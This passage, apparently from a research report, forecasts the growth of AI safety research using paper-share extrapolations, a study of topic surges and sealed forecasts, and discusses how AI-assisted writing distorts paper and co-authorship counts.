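| Independent discipline | Five or more universities have a department or doctoral programme in AI safety; the Alignment Journal publishes every year | No university has opened either |
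| Absorption | Other machine learning authors cite safety papers at least in proportion to safety's share of the literature; most safety authors also publish on other machine learning topics | Established safety authors send a falling share of their papers to the general conferences, while authors in control specialties do not |
| Lasting division | The share of safety papers with authors from more than one sector stays flat or falls; few researchers change sector | Joint papers between sectors become more common, even after allowing for larger teams |
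| Profession of auditors | A law requires outside audits of frontier models; several hundred people work full time as registered auditors | Legislators drop audit requirements, or let companies meet them with their own staff |

The thresholds are arbitrary, but setting them now prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the outcome. Degrees and registered auditors are also easier to count than safety staff, whose numbers in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* were partly guesses.

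### Extrapolating the share of safety papers

The simplest numerical forecast extends the yearly shares from the three-conference count. If the share itself kept growing at its average rate since 2019, it would pass 100% in 2032. Analysts can avoid this by extrapolating the odds instead. If s is the share of papers about safety, then

odds = s / (1 − s).

In 2019, 9 of 2,701 papers were about safety, so the odds were 9/2,692, or 0.0033. In 2026 the odds were 999/10,980, or 0.0910. They rose 27-fold in seven years, or about 1.60-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring the odds to 0.60 by 2030, and the share of papers about safety to 0.60/1.60, or about 38%.

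From 2025 to 2026, however, the odds grew only 1.41-fold. At that rate the share in 2030 would be about 26%. Other reasonable choices give results in between.

| Growth rate used | Yearly growth in odds | Safety's share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2019–2026 | 1.60 | 38% |
| The same, if 2019 had had five more safety papers | 1.50 | 32% |
| Average without the jump from 2023 to 2024 | 1.46 | 29% |
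| Latest year | 1.41 | 26% |

None of these is a sound forecast. The formula allows safety's share to approach 100%, but research on a single subject will level off far below that. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found the phrase "language model" among the keywords of 3,720 of 19,800 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2025, or 19%. Keywords miss many papers that use language models, but a 38% share for safety would still be twice that figure. If safety's share had a ceiling of 15%, the latest year's growth would bring it to about 14% in 2030. We cannot tell from the data so far where the ceiling is.

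The latest growth rate also depends on incomplete data, since the 2026 total does not include NeurIPS papers. NeurIPS accepted about 5,300 papers in 2025. If it accepts as many in 2026 and 10% are about safety, the growth rate becomes 1.50 and the forecast for 2030 becomes 33%. If 7% are about safety, the growth rate is 1.33 and the forecast is 21%.

Researchers could raise safety's share of papers just by relabelling their work, especially if safety becomes easier to fund and publish. Conversely, if ICML moved alignment papers into a separate track, as AAAI has done, a count of its main programme would show a sharp drop in safety research even if every author submitted the same work.

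### A study of topic surges

Khanbayov and Kurban looked for early signs that a topic would take off. They analysed 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the language conference ACL and the vision conference CVPR. Some topics stayed marginal for years and then surged. Papers on diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew more steadily, from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

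Their early-warning signature has four conditions:

- the topic first reached three papers a year within the previous three years;
- its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the two latest years;
- it appeared at three or more of the five conferences;
- it had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

The test of the signature used thresholds set on data up to 2021 and covered the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. A topic counted as having surged if its best year between 2023 and 2025 had at least three times as many papers as 2022. Thirty topics surged (13.5%), including 19 of the 71 that met all four conditions (27%) and 11 of the other 152 (7%). The signature therefore identified 63% of the surges, but nearly three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms.

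The test was easier to pass than it looks because the total number of papers at the five conferences grew 2.27-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic could triple its count while its share rose by only about a third. The test was also not completely out of sample, because Khanbayov and Kurban chose the four conditions after looking at five past surges, and at least two of those, in large language models and a technique for representing 3D scenes, came after 2022.

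The paper's detailed forecast for 2026–2028 includes one safety topic, mechanistic interpretability. The topic had 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, and the paper suggests it could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027. The abstract's list of topics to watch includes reasoning, AI agents and world models (learned simulations of an environment), but not mechanistic interpretability.

Interpretability as a whole grew 4.4-fold after 2022, but the signature missed it because the keyword was too old to meet the first condition. Mechanistic interpretability could pass because its name is newer. The signature therefore favours topics with new names, and the absence of older safety terms from the forecast is weak evidence about their prospects. Very small topics, such as control, may also fall below the five-paper minimum.

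Even a correct forecast for mechanistic interpretability would not show which of the four futures to expect. Three hundred papers a year at general conferences would fit absorption, but the researchers who wrote them could also be starting their own journals and degree programmes.

### Making forecasts that people can check

In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) proposes a way to judge such forecasts. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster fixes the date, the list of candidate topics, the rule for success and the comparison with chance. They then publish a digital fingerprint of the list, which later proves that nobody has changed the list.

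How well Gracia's software seems to forecast depends heavily on which random picks it is compared with. Only 1.4% of the biomedical topics Gracia tracked tripled in three years and reached 100 papers a year, so 120 random picks from all topics would include about two successes. But the software chose from a smaller group of promising candidates, and 120 random picks from that group would include about 27. The software's own lists had 85, though Gracia developed it with the results already known. Six sealed lists will provide a real test in 2029 and 2030.

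The same comparison would be useful for the study of AI topics, whose 13.5% base rate covers both old and new topics. If young topics generally surge more often, the signature may succeed partly because it selects them. Comparing its picks with a random draw from young topics alone would show how much of its success comes from this.

An analyst could seal a forecast for AI safety in the same way. It might list 20 safety topics, or predict how many universities will offer a doctorate in the subject by 2029. A base rate for the doctorate forecast could come from other young fields of similar size, including those that never got a degree programme.

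### When AI systems do the research

All these forecasts assume that the number of papers roughly reflects how much work people are doing. AI systems are weakening that link. Resolution plans to combine human researchers with AI models in what it calls "semiautomated" alignment research, and will spend part of its grant on computing power for the models. Gracia is the sole listed author of the study of sealed bets, but used AI agents for the measurements and the draft.

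Suppose 1,000 people write 500 papers a year, with four authors on each. Each person is on two papers, and the papers create 3,000 co-authorship links. With AI tools, the same people write 2,000 papers a year in pairs. Each person is now on four papers, but the number of links has fallen to 2,000. The field still has 1,000 people, many of whom have replaced a human colleague with software. A reader of the publication records could wrongly infer from the paper count that the field had quadrupled in size, and from the co-authorship network that its members were drifting apart.

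AI is unlikely to speed up every subject equally, which weakens the case for measuring safety research by its share of all papers rather than by the raw count. An AI agent can run many red-teaming experiments without help, but a study of how hospital staff use an AI system still needs staff to take part. Resolution argues that AI models can now make real progress on theory, where researchers have more ways to check whether an answer is right. If so, alignment theory could grow quickly without attracting many new people, and the mix of topics would partly reflect which kinds of research are easiest to automate.

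AI-written papers could also distort citation networks. A model that chooses references by similar wording may cite work that the human authors have never read, which would make separate communities look better connected than they are. It may also keep recommending the same famous papers.

Conferences were already growing fast before AI systems could do much research on their own. The five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's study accepted 2,445 papers in 2017, 8,733 in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025. ICLR grew nearly nineteenfold over that period. The growth therefore doesn't show how many papers AI wrote, but it leaves organisers little spare capacity to review more. ICML has already had to make rules about AI-assisted reviewing.

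If organisers respond by limiting how many papers each person can submit, the limit will affect the counts too. With a limit of five, someone who used to submit twelve papers has to drop seven or submit them under other people's names. Paper counts could then fall, or author counts rise, even if the research hasn't changed. An analyst should record the date of every such rule and compare safety with control specialties at the same conference, since the rule would apply to all of them.

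Counting each person once per year, however many papers they write, would remove much of the inflation. It would still miss people who do safety research without publishing, and it would include anyone named on a paper without contributing to it.
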